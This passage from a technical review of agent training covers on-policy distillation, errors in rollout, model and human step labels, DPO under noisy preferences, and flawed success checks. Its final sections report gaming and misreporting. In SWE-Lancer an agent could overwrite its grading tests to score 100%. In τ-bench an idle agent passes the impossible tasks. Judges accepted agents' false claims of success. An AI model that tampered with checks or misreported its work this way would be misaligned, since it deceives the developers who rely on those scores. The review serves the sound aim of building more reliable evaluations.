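| 4 billion | 20.4 | 26.5 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| 9 billion | 21.7 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 40.0 | 41.4 |

For the largest model, Agentic-DPO nearly doubled the success rate of SFT. Its 1.4-point lead over GRPO is smaller than the variation between runs, so the two performed about equally well. The varied formats added only 2 points to SFT, so most of the gain came from contrasting the expert's actions with the model's mistakes. The formats helped much more on StableToolBench, a test of choosing software tools, where they raised the smallest model from 57.1% to 83.4%. The full method reached 90.9%.

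ETO's average for the largest model comes from runs with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Chen and Yuille attribute this variation to ETO's use of whole trajectories, which makes the effect of each action harder to learn.

These results weaken the case for tree search when good demonstrations exist. Much of the benefit of rejected actions apparently comes from showing the model its own likely mistakes, which a developer can collect without finding out where they lead. But the comparison was with GRPO, which makes separate attempts from the start of a task, so we don't know whether tree search would have done better than either method.

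Agentic-DPO also requires successful trajectories, usually collected by running an expert in the environment, and the model must first be trained to imitate them. Without this imitation stage, its accuracy on StableToolBench was 0% because the program couldn't parse its output. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that the method creates preferences only in situations that the experts reached. It therefore suits tasks whose important decisions appear in the demonstrations, and leaves much of the compounding-error problem unsolved.

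Like D²PO, Agentic-DPO can reject valid alternatives. If the expert found a customer by name and postcode, for example, a lookup by email address becomes a rejected action even if it works just as well. IPR's rollouts could show that the lookup works, but Agentic-DPO has no outcome to check. The problem may grow as the model improves, because a better model's most probable alternative is more likely to be valid.

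### A stronger model that corrects the agent's own attempts

On-policy distillation addresses compounding error by taking the agent's own attempts as the starting point, as DAgger did. A smaller student model attempts the task, and a stronger teacher model assesses every token the student wrote. The teacher doesn't have to write a solution. It computes how probable each token would have been if the teacher had been writing from the same point. The training signal for token $a_t$ after the preceding text $s_t$ is

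$$\log \pi_T(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the signal is +0.4. Training ends up pulling the student toward the teacher's probabilities in the situations the student actually reaches. It uses no preference pairs, but the signal still tells the student which of its choices the teacher would make more or less often.

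Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares on-policy distillation to a chess coach who grades each of a learner's moves. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach a beginner's positions, and reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. The article cites the Qwen3 team's results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Starting from a similar model, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% using 1,800.

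Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, tested the method on agents. They trained Qwen3 students for 150 steps with GRPO, with on-policy distillation, or with ATOD, which combines the two and gradually shifts the weight from the teacher's signal to the environment's reward. The two smaller students had a 4-billion-parameter teacher, and the largest had a 30-billion-parameter teacher. Both teachers had already been trained with GRPO. The table gives success rates in percent.

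| Student size | Benchmark | GRPO | Distillation | ATOD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | ALFWorld | 30.47 | 76.56 | 82.81 | 76.56 |
| 0.6 billion | WebShop | 29.69 | 85.16 | 86.72 | 82.03 |
| 1.7 billion | ALFWorld | 31.25 | 72.66 | 80.47 | 76.56 |
| 1.7 billion | WebShop | 47.66 | 77.34 | 89.06 | 82.03 |
| 4 billion | ALFWorld | 76.56 | 80.47 | 85.16 | 80.47 |
| 4 billion | WebShop | 82.03 | 75.00 | 78.91 | 75.78 |

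The smallest student completed less than 1% of ALFWorld tasks before training, so it rarely earned a reward that GRPO could use. The teacher's signal was useful from the first attempt, and after distillation the student performed as well as a model about seven times its size.

In WebShop, however, the largest student did better with GRPO alone than with either method that used a teacher. The teacher was much larger but succeeded less often than the student could by learning from rewards. A developer therefore has to test the teacher on the task itself rather than rely on its size.

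In long tasks, errors can also compound for the teacher. *TurnOPD* (2026) explains that the student's early actions change later observations, and so the situations in which the teacher has to give guidance. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) warns that the student's mistakes can lead to situations where the teacher is unreliable. Experiments in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) support this concern. The student's text became steadily less probable under the teacher as a trajectory went on, and longer training didn't solve the problem. The paper's remedy is to let the teacher take some turns early in training and gradually hand them over to the student.

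A teacher can disagree strongly with a student even where following the teacher wouldn't help, so *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) tests the teacher's actions by their outcomes. It tries the teacher's action at a point in the student's attempt, continues the task to the end, and strengthens the teacher's signal at that point if the result improves. This brings back some of the branching that distillation otherwise avoids, and the computation that branching requires.

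### How the sources compare

Chen and Yuille provide the fairest comparison of training time, because they used the same starting models, expert trajectories and tests for each method. On τ-bench, a training step took 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO as with SFT, and 13.6 times as long with GRPO. Tan and colleagues gave all their methods the same students and the same number of steps, but their distilled students also benefited from the reinforcement learning that had produced the teacher. The comparison should include the time spent on that training unless a suitable teacher already exists.

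None of these papers compares its method with tree search under equal conditions. In ALFWorld, ETO reached about 72%, on-policy distillation up to 80%, and the search-trained planner MCTS-EP 92%. The methods used different base models and training data, so we can't rank them by these figures.

Training on outcomes gives an agent a clear way to surpass its expert or teacher. ETO's agent beat GPT-4 on WebShop, although GPT-4 had produced some of the demonstrations, and D²PO's household planner outscored the GPT-4o model that had graded its data. On-policy distillation alone pulls the student toward the teacher and doesn't reward it for doing better. The smallest student did beat its teacher on WebShop by 3 points, but all of the scores are multiples of 1/128, and if the test had 128 tasks, the lead is only four tasks. With the environment's reward added, the students beat their teachers in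 all six rows of the table.

The sources also differ in the range of behaviour they can teach. Demonstrations can introduce an action that the agent would never have tried. On-policy distillation assesses only what the student writes, so it cannot reinforce a good action that the student never attempts. Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts with SFT on a teacher's solutions, which makes new behaviour possible, and then uses distillation to refine it. On-policy distillation also tends to concentrate the student on one of the teacher's ways of doing a task rather than several. Search also depends on what the policy proposes, but it can reward a successful action that no expert demonstrated and to which a teacher would have assigned a low probability.

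## Errors in step labels: rollouts, model judges and human annotators compared

Song and colleagues got a worse agent when they judged each step by a single continuation, while Xiong and colleagues got a better one when they averaged five rollouts. The number of rollouts matters, but some label errors remain however many a developer runs. Most research on these errors concerns mathematics, because an expert can mark the first wrong step in a written solution and researchers can then check automatic labels against the expert's.

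### Labelling a step by where it leads

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes a way to label the steps of a solution without human annotators. A model first writes a solution in steps. A model called the completer finishes the solution eight times from the end of each step, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct one. Under "hard" labeling, a step is good if at least one of the eight answers is right. A "soft" label is the share of the eight that are right, so three correct answers give 0.375.

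Developers use these labels to train a process judge, a model that scores individual steps before the outcome is known. Most papers call it a process reward model. Once trained, it can score new steps without rollouts.

The soft label estimates the action value, which Monte Carlo tree search also estimates by averaging. The hard label records only whether at least one of the completer's attempts from that point succeeded.

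### Chance, the completer and repaired mistakes

The simplest source of error is chance. Suppose two sibling actions truly lead to success 60% and 40% of the time, and a developer runs three rollouts from each. About 28% of such comparisons end in a tie, and about 25% of the rest rank the worse action higher. MCTS-EP reports using three simulations in its search, which provide no more evidence than this. Requiring a gap of at least two successes lowers the error rate to about 15%, but keeps only 27% of the comparisons instead of 72%. Without a minimum gap, more rollouts reduce errors slowly, with 17% of untied comparisons still wrong at eight rollouts per action and 10% at sixteen.

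If a hard label counts a step as good when any rollout from it succeeds, extra rollouts make a poor step more likely to get a good label. A step with a 10% success rate would pass 57% of the time with eight rollouts and 97% of the time with 32.

The label also depends on the strength of the model that completes the rollouts. From a correct step in a hard problem, a strong model that succeeds 60% of the time will fail all eight rollouts in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. A weak model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all eight in 43% of cases, so the step is wrongly labeled incorrect in those cases.

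A bad step can also get a good label because the completer corrects the mistake or reaches the right answer by luck. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) estimated how often this happens by having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct continue each of 256 solutions 32 times from every step. Success rates were generally above 50% after correct steps and below 15% after wrong ones. A hard label can hide this difference, because a wrong step with a 15% success rate would pass the eight-rollout test 73% of the time, and one with a 5% rate would pass 34% of the time.

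A stronger completer doesn't eliminate label errors. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels on the same steps and found only 61% to 67% agreement. Labels from a completer with 32 billion parameters agreed 63% of the time, slightly less than those from one with 1.5 billion. This is probably because a stronger model fails less often after a correct step but also repairs more mistakes.

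### What experts find in the same solutions

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a model finds mistakes in 3,400 written solutions to mathematics problems. The problems come from four sources: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions. For each solution, the model under test must identify the first wrong step or conclude that there is none.

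The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts examined each solution to be labelled, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts gave the same answer. The first three had all agreed on only 48% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained. Human labels are the best standard available, but people also find it hard to locate errors, and the benchmark leaves out the cases on which they disagreed most.

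The experts also found a faulty step in many solutions with a correct final answer: 3.5% of them for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, a correct answer was therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning. Outcome-based labels rely on the final answer, so their errors are likely to become more common as problems get harder.

### The Qwen team's comparison

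In January 2025, the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models compared the three sources of labels directly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report the results in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained process judges with 7 billion parameters on four datasets:

- about 440,000 solutions with the original Math-Shepherd labels;
- 860,000 new solutions with hard labels from eight rollouts per step;
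- the same 860,000 solutions with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that read each solution and assessed every step;
- 264,000 samples from PRM800K, an existing dataset that people had labelled.

Each judge then took two tests. In the first, a model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the judge chose the one with the highest product of step scores. The judge's score is the share of chosen answers that were correct, averaged over seven sets of problems. The second test was ProcessBench. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the judge found the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions it accepted. The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. The last two columns show these shares as percentages for Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

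| Source of labels | Best of 8 | ProcessBench average | Wrong step found | Correct solution accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 64.3 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 95.0 |
| Rollouts, new data | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.1 | 54.4 |
| Stronger model | 65.3 | 46.5 | 22.3 | 95.4 |
| People | 64.9 | 56.5 | 29.8 | 86.3 |

On ProcessBench, the judge trained on human labels performed best, with the least data, and the one trained on rollout labels performed worst. The comparison between rollouts and the stronger model is the fairest because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels came from a separate dataset of MATH problems, so some of their advantage could come from the solutions rather than the labels. But the judge trained on human labels also did best on both Olympiad-level sets, despite being trained only on MATH problems, which makes this explanation less likely.

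The last two columns show different kinds of error. The judge trained on the new rollout labels missed most mistakes in Omni-MATH and rejected almost half of the correct solutions. These rejections would be expected if the completer often failed after correct steps in hard problems, because the judge would then have been trained on correct steps labelled as mistakes. The judge trained on the stronger model's labels rarely rejected a correct solution, but it found the wrong step in fewer than a quarter of the faulty ones.

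### Why the two tests disagree

The order almost reverses when the judges choose the best of eight answers. The new rollout labels come first, and human labels beat only the old Math-Shepherd data. This test scores only the final answer, so a judge that marks solutions down for faulty steps may reject a right answer and choose a wrong one. A judge trained on rollouts has an advantage because it has learned to predict whether the final answer will be right.

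Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation on the ProcessBench solutions that combine a right answer with a faulty step. A judge trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the faulty step in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four sets, while one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Several publicly available judges gave their lowest score to the last step, where the answer appears, in more than 40% of solutions, because they had partly learned to assess the answer instead of the reasoning.

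The best way to combine step scores also depends on where the labels came from. A rollout label at step five already estimates the chance of success from that step on, so multiplying it by the estimates for earlier steps counts the same risk several times. Judges trained on rollout labels did better with the last step's score alone, while those trained on human or stronger-model labels did better with the product or minimum of the step scores.

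The four judges scored between 64.3% and 65.9% on this test, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%. With differences this small, developers relying on this test alone would have little reason to prefer one source of labels to another.

### How model judges go wrong

A model judge labels an action by reading it, so its errors don't come from unlucky rollouts. When comparing two answers, a judge can favour one because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because the judge or a closely related model wrote it.

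How much these biases matter depends on how a system asks for labels. In D²PO, GPT-4o scored each household action separately, so the order of options could not influence it. Agent Q's critic picks web actions from a list, and the order of the list could affect its choice. A developer can test for this by asking again with the order reversed, and can discard pairs whose verdict changes. A bias toward length is a risk when the judge also reads the agent's reasoning, because the judge might prefer a worse action with a longer justification. A judge's preference for its own writing matters more when one action comes from the agent and the other from the judge or a related model. When both actions are siblings from the same policy, the preference applies to both.

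The Qwen results show another bias, leniency. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 91% of the correct solutions but found the wrong step in only 37% of the faulty ones. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which is specialized for mathematics, accepted 96% of the correct solutions and found the wrong step in 19% of the faulty ones. All the solutions in ProcessBench came from Qwen and Llama models, so the leniency could partly be a preference for familiar writing. The test can't distinguish that from a failure to see the mistake.

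Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are for the kind of judges that early systems such as D²PO could use, not current ones.

### Combining two labellers

Zhang and colleagues improved their labels by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the stronger model put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A judge trained on these solutions did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on the stronger model's labels for the full set.

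They then applied the filter to 3 million samples, which left 1.5 million. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the remaining samples scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter model that had filtered them. On the best-of-8 test, the judge reached 67.6%, compared with 66.2% for choosing the most common answer. The method probably works because the two labellers fail for different reasons. Rollouts fail when the rest of the problem is hard, and the model fails when it overlooks a mistake, so they seldom agree on an incorrect label.

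The researchers also tried stricter rules for the rollouts, such as requiring at least two successes out of eight to call a step good. Each increase in the threshold made the judge worse on both tests. A step with one success in eight may be a mistake that the completer repaired or a correct step in a hard problem, and a higher threshold labels both as bad.

### Correcting rollout labels without a stronger judge

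In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied where rollout labels go wrong by measuring how often the completer solved each ProcessBench problem from the beginning, which they call self-confidence. When self-confidence was low, the labels tended to place the first error too early, because the completer failed even after correct steps. With stronger Qwen completers, labels that placed the error too late occurred mostly on problems with high self-confidence, where the completer could repair mistakes. On those problems, the label was usually close to the true error, often only a step or two late.

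Their method uses these patterns in three ways. It trains mainly on problems with high self-confidence. It runs rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers and treats solutions with right answers as correct throughout, which saves most of the computation. Near the predicted error, it replaces the hard label with

$$\min\left(\frac{c}{SC},\, 1\right)$$

where $c$ is the success rate after the step and $SC$ is the self-confidence on that problem. If three of eight rollouts succeed on a problem that the completer normally solves half the time, the label is 0.75 instead of 0.375.

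A SCAN judge trained on 101,000 samples from a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as a judge trained on human labels (56.5). Adding samples from two other completers raised the score to 59.1. Ding and colleagues describe this as an improvement from 19.9, but 19.9 was the untrained model's score when prompted to act as a critic. A better comparison is the 28.9 scored by a judge trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. The average also doesn't show that the final SCAN judge rejected many more correct solutions on Omni-MATH than the judge trained on human labels. It accepted only 53% of them, compared with 86%, though it found more of the wrong steps, 38% compared with 30%.

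To catch mistakes that are repaired later in a rollout, Xie and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters read each successful rollout. If a later step explicitly corrects the step being labeled, the program counts that rollout as a failure. This raised agreement with human labels to between 67% and 69%. They then trained a judge on the new labels, replaced any label that differed strongly from the judge's prediction, and trained again, repeating this three times.

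On ProcessBench, a judge trained on the plain rollout labels averaged 30.4. Removing repaired mistakes raised the average to 44.3, and the repeated training raised it to 57.4. In one solution, a step treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 times 37. The first judge gave this step 89 out of 100, and the final one gave it 36.

Letting a judge rewrite its own training labels could also reinforce its mistakes. Xie and colleagues argue that this is safe because few wrong labels remain after the first correction, but roughly 30% of the corrected labels still differed from the human ones. Their results still improved in every round. The gain in choosing answers was modest. In one best-of-8 test, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as the 75.8% from picking the most common answer.

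Labels on steps after the first mistake are also doubtful. Many datasets mark all of these steps as wrong, although some may be sound deductions from a false premise. Li and Li trained a judge to rank correct steps above wrong ones by a margin, but not to rank the wrong steps against each other. When the judge chose from 128 solutions by one model, 44.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 40.2% when training also ranked the wrong steps.

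They also tested an ordinary judge, trained to classify each step as right or wrong, on choosing among solutions by Llama-3-70B. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% with eight candidates to 39.8% with 128. More candidates give the judge more chances to pick a wrong solution that it overrates. With the ranking method, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.4% over the same range.

Automatic labels can still be unreliable. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reported a very low ProcessBench score for a judge trained on pseudo-labels, and took this as a sign that reliable step labels are hard to get that way. But the best judge in its comparison, the Qwen team's, was also trained on automatic labels, which had passed the filter described above.

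### Using the success count as evidence

A success rate of 1 in 16 is weak evidence that a step is good, but a hard label treats it like 16 in 16. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, using 565,000 solutions to problems with images and 16 rollouts per step. Their method selects whole solutions rather than single labels. Each solution gets the score

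$$\big(p(1-p) + \alpha\big)\,R$$

where $p$ is the share of its steps with a good label, $R$ is the average success rate of those steps, and $\alpha$ is a small constant, 0.05 in the main experiments. The first factor favours solutions that contain both good and bad steps. The second lowers the score of solutions whose good labels rest on few successes. With half its steps labelled good, a solution scores 0.24 if those steps have an average success rate of 0.8, and 0.03 if the rate is 0.1.

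One of the two models scored 65.5 on a human-labelled test when trained on the best tenth of the data, compared with 65.1 when trained on all of it and 62.9 on a random tenth. Most of the benefit came from selecting for a mixture of good and bad steps. With a quarter of the data, selecting for this mixture alone gave 64.7, and also selecting for reliability raised the score to 65.5. Selecting for reliability alone gave 62.8, less than the 63.4 from a random quarter, probably because the most reliable solutions contain few mistakes to learn from.

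Changing the weakest good labels to bad lowered the score. With the full data, it fell from 65.1 to 64.3 when a step needed at least two successes to count as good, and to 63.0 when it needed at least three. This agrees with the Qwen team's result for text problems. Giving uncertain labels less influence is better than reversing them.

In May 2026, the same group proposed a judge that also predicts how reliable its own score is. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, call it BetaPRM. For each step it predicts a probability distribution over the true success rate, with a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$. Training makes the observed number of successes as likely as possible under this distribution, instead of pushing the prediction toward the observed rate. The uncertainty of the score is

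$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

If $\mu$ is 0.75, the uncertainty is about 0.22 when $\kappa$ is 3 and 0.04 when $\kappa$ is 99.

BetaPRM was 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate than a standard judge at choosing the best of 16 answers to visual mathematics problems, depending on the base model. The selection rule also penalized solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain comes from the training and the rule together.

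The same idea could apply to preference pairs. Suppose that before any rollouts, all success rates between 0 and 1 seem equally likely. If action A then succeeds in two of three rollouts and B in one of three, the probability that A is truly better is 76%. If A succeeds in all three and B in none, it's 99%. A developer could store these probabilities with the pairs instead of treating both preferences as certain.

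### What wrong pairs do to DPO

Suppose A is truly better than B, but a share $\varepsilon$ of the stored pairs for this choice are the wrong way round. Let $z$ be the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has shifted the policy toward A. The average loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-z)$$

and its minimum is where $\sigma(z) = 1-\varepsilon$. If no pairs are wrong, the loss keeps falling as $z$ grows. If 25% are wrong, the best value of $z$ is 1.10. The policy still moves toward the better action, but now only up to a limit. With $\beta = 1$, the limit multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 59,000, so in practice there is hardly any limit.

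This calculation assumes that the same choice appears in the data many times. In agent data, most situations appear only once. A large model can memorize each label, including the wrong ones, which teach it the worse action in that situation. The harm depends on how much the model generalizes from similar situations where the labels are right.

At the start of training, each wrong pair cancels the effect of a right one, so the useful signal depends on the surplus of right pairs over wrong ones. In the earlier example with success rates of 60% and 40%, suppose we make 100 comparisons with three rollouts per step. Storing every untied comparison gives 54 right pairs and 18 wrong ones, a surplus of 36. Requiring a gap of at least two successes gives 23 right and 4 wrong, a surplus of 19. The stricter rule produces cleaner data but loses almost half of the useful signal. It makes more sense when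 the model is likely to memorize its training data than when pairs are scarce.

Two variants of DPO use an estimate of $\varepsilon$ in the loss. Let $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ be the ordinary loss for a pair. Conservative DPO replaces it with

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

so that training stops pushing once the preference matches the assumed reliability of the label. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* did this with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each pair, based on visit counts. The variant limits how far one wrong pair can move the policy, but it also weakens correct preferences. If 25% of the pairs really are wrong and the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.25, the best value of $z$ for a repeated choice falls from 1.10 to 0.51.

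Robust DPO instead subtracts the expected effect of the wrong pairs:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss from correct labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it becomes $1.5\,\ell(z) - 0.5\,\ell(-z)$. The correction holds only on average, so a single wrong pair pushes the policy harder than it would without correction, and the push from each pair never fades to zero. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5, the denominator approaches zero and the training signal becomes very noisy.

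Both variants assume that errors occur at random and at a known rate, so they do little against systematic errors. If a judge always prefers the action with the longer justification, it mislabels every case where the better action has the shorter one. An overall error rate of 10% could then mean that one kind of decision is labelled wrongly every time, and neither formula can identify which kind.

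### From mathematics to agents

In any task, rollout labels are noisy when there are few samples, and they depend on the model that completes the rollouts. But an agent's actions usually matter through their consequences, whereas a false statement in mathematics is wrong even if the final answer is right. If a household robot opens the wrong cabinet, closes it and finishes the task, it is hard to justify a low score for opening the cabinet from the result alone. A preference pair should favor the action that gives the agent a better chance of success, and rollouts measure that chance directly, including the agent's ability to recover.

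The ProcessBench ranking therefore doesn't transfer directly to agents. Choosing the best of eight answers is closer to what an agent developer wants, and there the sources of labels were almost equal. Repairs aren't always harmless, though. An agent that charges a customer's card by mistake and then refunds it may pass the final check, but the first action was still bad. A judge that looks at each step could notice this. (A final check that accepts unfinished or wrong work is a separate problem, which affects every rollout that relies on it.)

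Running rollouts is a larger obstacle here than in mathematics. Labelling a 14-step restaurant booking with eight rollouts per step would take 112 more attempts, each of which might reserve a real table. SCAN's savings would help, but it favours problems that the completer usually solves, so it would leave out the tasks where the agent most needs to improve.

Some of the corrections also have different effects when a developer applies them to sibling actions. SCAN's division by self-confidence widens the gap between siblings without changing their order, because both belong to the same task and have the same divisor. On a task that the agent solves 40% of the time, success rates of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, which would pass a minimum gap of 0.5. The evidence is no stronger, so more noise can enter the data. Removing repaired mistakes could penalize actions from which the agent reliably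 recovers.

The Qwen team's rule that two labellers must agree seems easier to transfer. When the critic disagrees with a preference that the outcomes support, a program using this rule would discard the pair, whereas Agent Q can let the critic overturn the preference.

None of these papers tests its corrections on agents that act in an environment. They measure how well a judge finds mistakes or chooses answers, not how well a policy performs after DPO on the corrected labels. D²PO, MCTS-EP and Agent Q also do not report what share of their pairs was wrong. With a simulator that can restore a state, they could have estimated this share by running many more rollouts from both actions in a sample of stored pairs. If two actions had success rates of 60% and 40%, 100 rollouts from each would rank the worse one higher in fewer than 1 in 500 cases.

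## When the success check itself is wrong

Running more rollouts gives a better estimate of how often an action leads to a pass. If the success check makes mistakes, this pass rate differs from how often the action leads to success, and extra rollouts don't remove the difference.

A false positive is a failed attempt that passes the check, and a false negative is a successful attempt that the check rejects. Suppose an action truly leads to success with probability $p$, and the check passes a share $t$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures. The rollouts then estimate

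$$t\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for two sibling actions, the errors shrink the gap between them but don't change their order. For example, with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.425.

The search can rank a worse action above a better one when the worse action's failures often look like successes. Suppose action A succeeds half the time and, at these error rates, passes the check 47.5% of the time. Action B succeeds only 10% of the time, but the check passes 60% of its failures, so B passes 63% of the time. With four rollouts of each action, the search ranks B higher in 54% of comparisons and A higher in 21%, and the rest are ties. With 100 rollouts of each, it ranks B higher about 98% of the time.

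### How a few errors fill the data

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at difficult tasks and succeeds in 100 of them. A check that passes 90% of successes and 5% of failures will pass 90 successes and 45 failures. A third of the trajectories marked successful are therefore failures, even though the check classifies 94.5% of all attempts correctly.

The share of passes that are actually failures depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. With the same check, only 5% of passes are failures if the agent succeeds half the time, but 85% are if it succeeds 1% of the time. The labels are therefore worst on the hardest tasks and early in training, when the agent has few real successes to learn from.

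With a 10% success rate, a third of the attempts that pass the check are really failures, and SFT on the passes would train the agent to imitate them. If the developer instead uses DPO and pairs passes with rejected attempts at random, fewer than 1 in 200 pairs prefer a real failure to a real success. But in about a third of the pairs both attempts failed, and one is preferred only because it passed the check.

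Search makes a faulty success check more harmful because it keeps trying until something passes. If an agent cannot do a task and each failed attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing the check, 20 attempts will produce at least one "success" 64% of the time. A learned simulator that wrongly predicts success has the same effect.

### Expert labels for web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often checks of web agents are wrong. It collected 1,302 trajectories from agents running on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, across five benchmarks. Six experts on web agents reviewed each attempt's screenshots, actions and reasoning and decided whether it had succeeded. A second expert relabelled part of the data and agreed with the first on 89.3% of that part.

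They then compared the expert labels with those from 12 model judges and from the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. These checks are programs that compare the agent's answer or the site's final state with a stored solution. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge or check accepted.

| Check | Precision | Recall |
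|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o judge, page structure as text | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge, screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge, page structure as text | 64.3 | 89.8 |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each one accepted were failures. The rules were more precise but missed 44% of the successes. For example, a rule rejected a correct answer about which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine because the agent wrote a full sentence instead of exactly "Acadia National Park".

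For every 100 real successes, a developer using the rules would get 56 of them, plus 11 failures. With the GPT-4o judge, the developer would get 83 of them, plus 36 failures. Choosing the judge over the rules therefore adds 27 good examples and 25 bad ones.

The judges often accepted the agent's own account. One agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the wrong one but wrote that it was correct, and the judge accepted this. Another had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge still counted it as bought. Agent Q also relied on a model judge, GPT-4V, for its restaurant bookings. Lù and colleagues point out that such systems test their judges only indirectly, by checking whether the trained agent improves.

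A passing attempt may also have harmful side effects, such as buying extra products. The experts recorded these separately. When a GPT-4o mini judge reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

These figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025. A judge's precision also depends on how often the agents succeed, so the same judge would have higher precision with a stronger agent.

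The expert labels contain errors too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert rechecked 30 attempts labeled as successes in AgentRewardBench and rejected 8. In one of those 8, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot.

More recent audits confirm that rule-based checks reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 of them (10.7%) the agent had completed the task, and in another 7 the task itself was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. WebArena's checks were wrong in 5 of the 23 failures reviewed, while WorkArena's, which inspect the records in a business database, had no clear errors in 24 failures.

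The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, while the 44% from AgentRewardBench is a share of real successes, so the two are not directly comparable. If an agent fails most of the time, most of the attempts a check rejects can be real failures even if the check misses many successes.

### Tasks passed without being done

For training on difficult tasks, false positives are usually the greater danger. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flawed success checks in seven. Some of the flaws were large:

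- In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. An agent passes by leaving the database as it was, so one that does nothing passes all of them. It would outscore an agent based on GPT-4o, which completed 35% of the airline tasks.
- SWE-Lancer tests software engineering. The agent could overwrite the tests that graded it, and so score 100% without solving any task.
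- KernelBench tests code for graphics processors on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape. Code that fails on other shapes can pass, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

Errors also made some scores too low. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

A tree search on the τ-bench tasks would label an agent that never replied the same as one that looked up the ticket rules and correctly refused. Doing nothing also takes fewer steps, so a method that ranks shorter successes higher, such as MCTS-EP, could mark the agent that never replied as the better choice.

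Robot simulators have similar faults, even though a program can read the exact position of every object. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) cites a manual audit that found 22 bugs in several robot benchmarks. In one benchmark, RoboTwin, the checks read the commanded gripper value, which may differ from what the gripper did. The paper uses a language model to compare the instruction for every task in three benchmarks with the code that checks for success.

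### How often agents cheat

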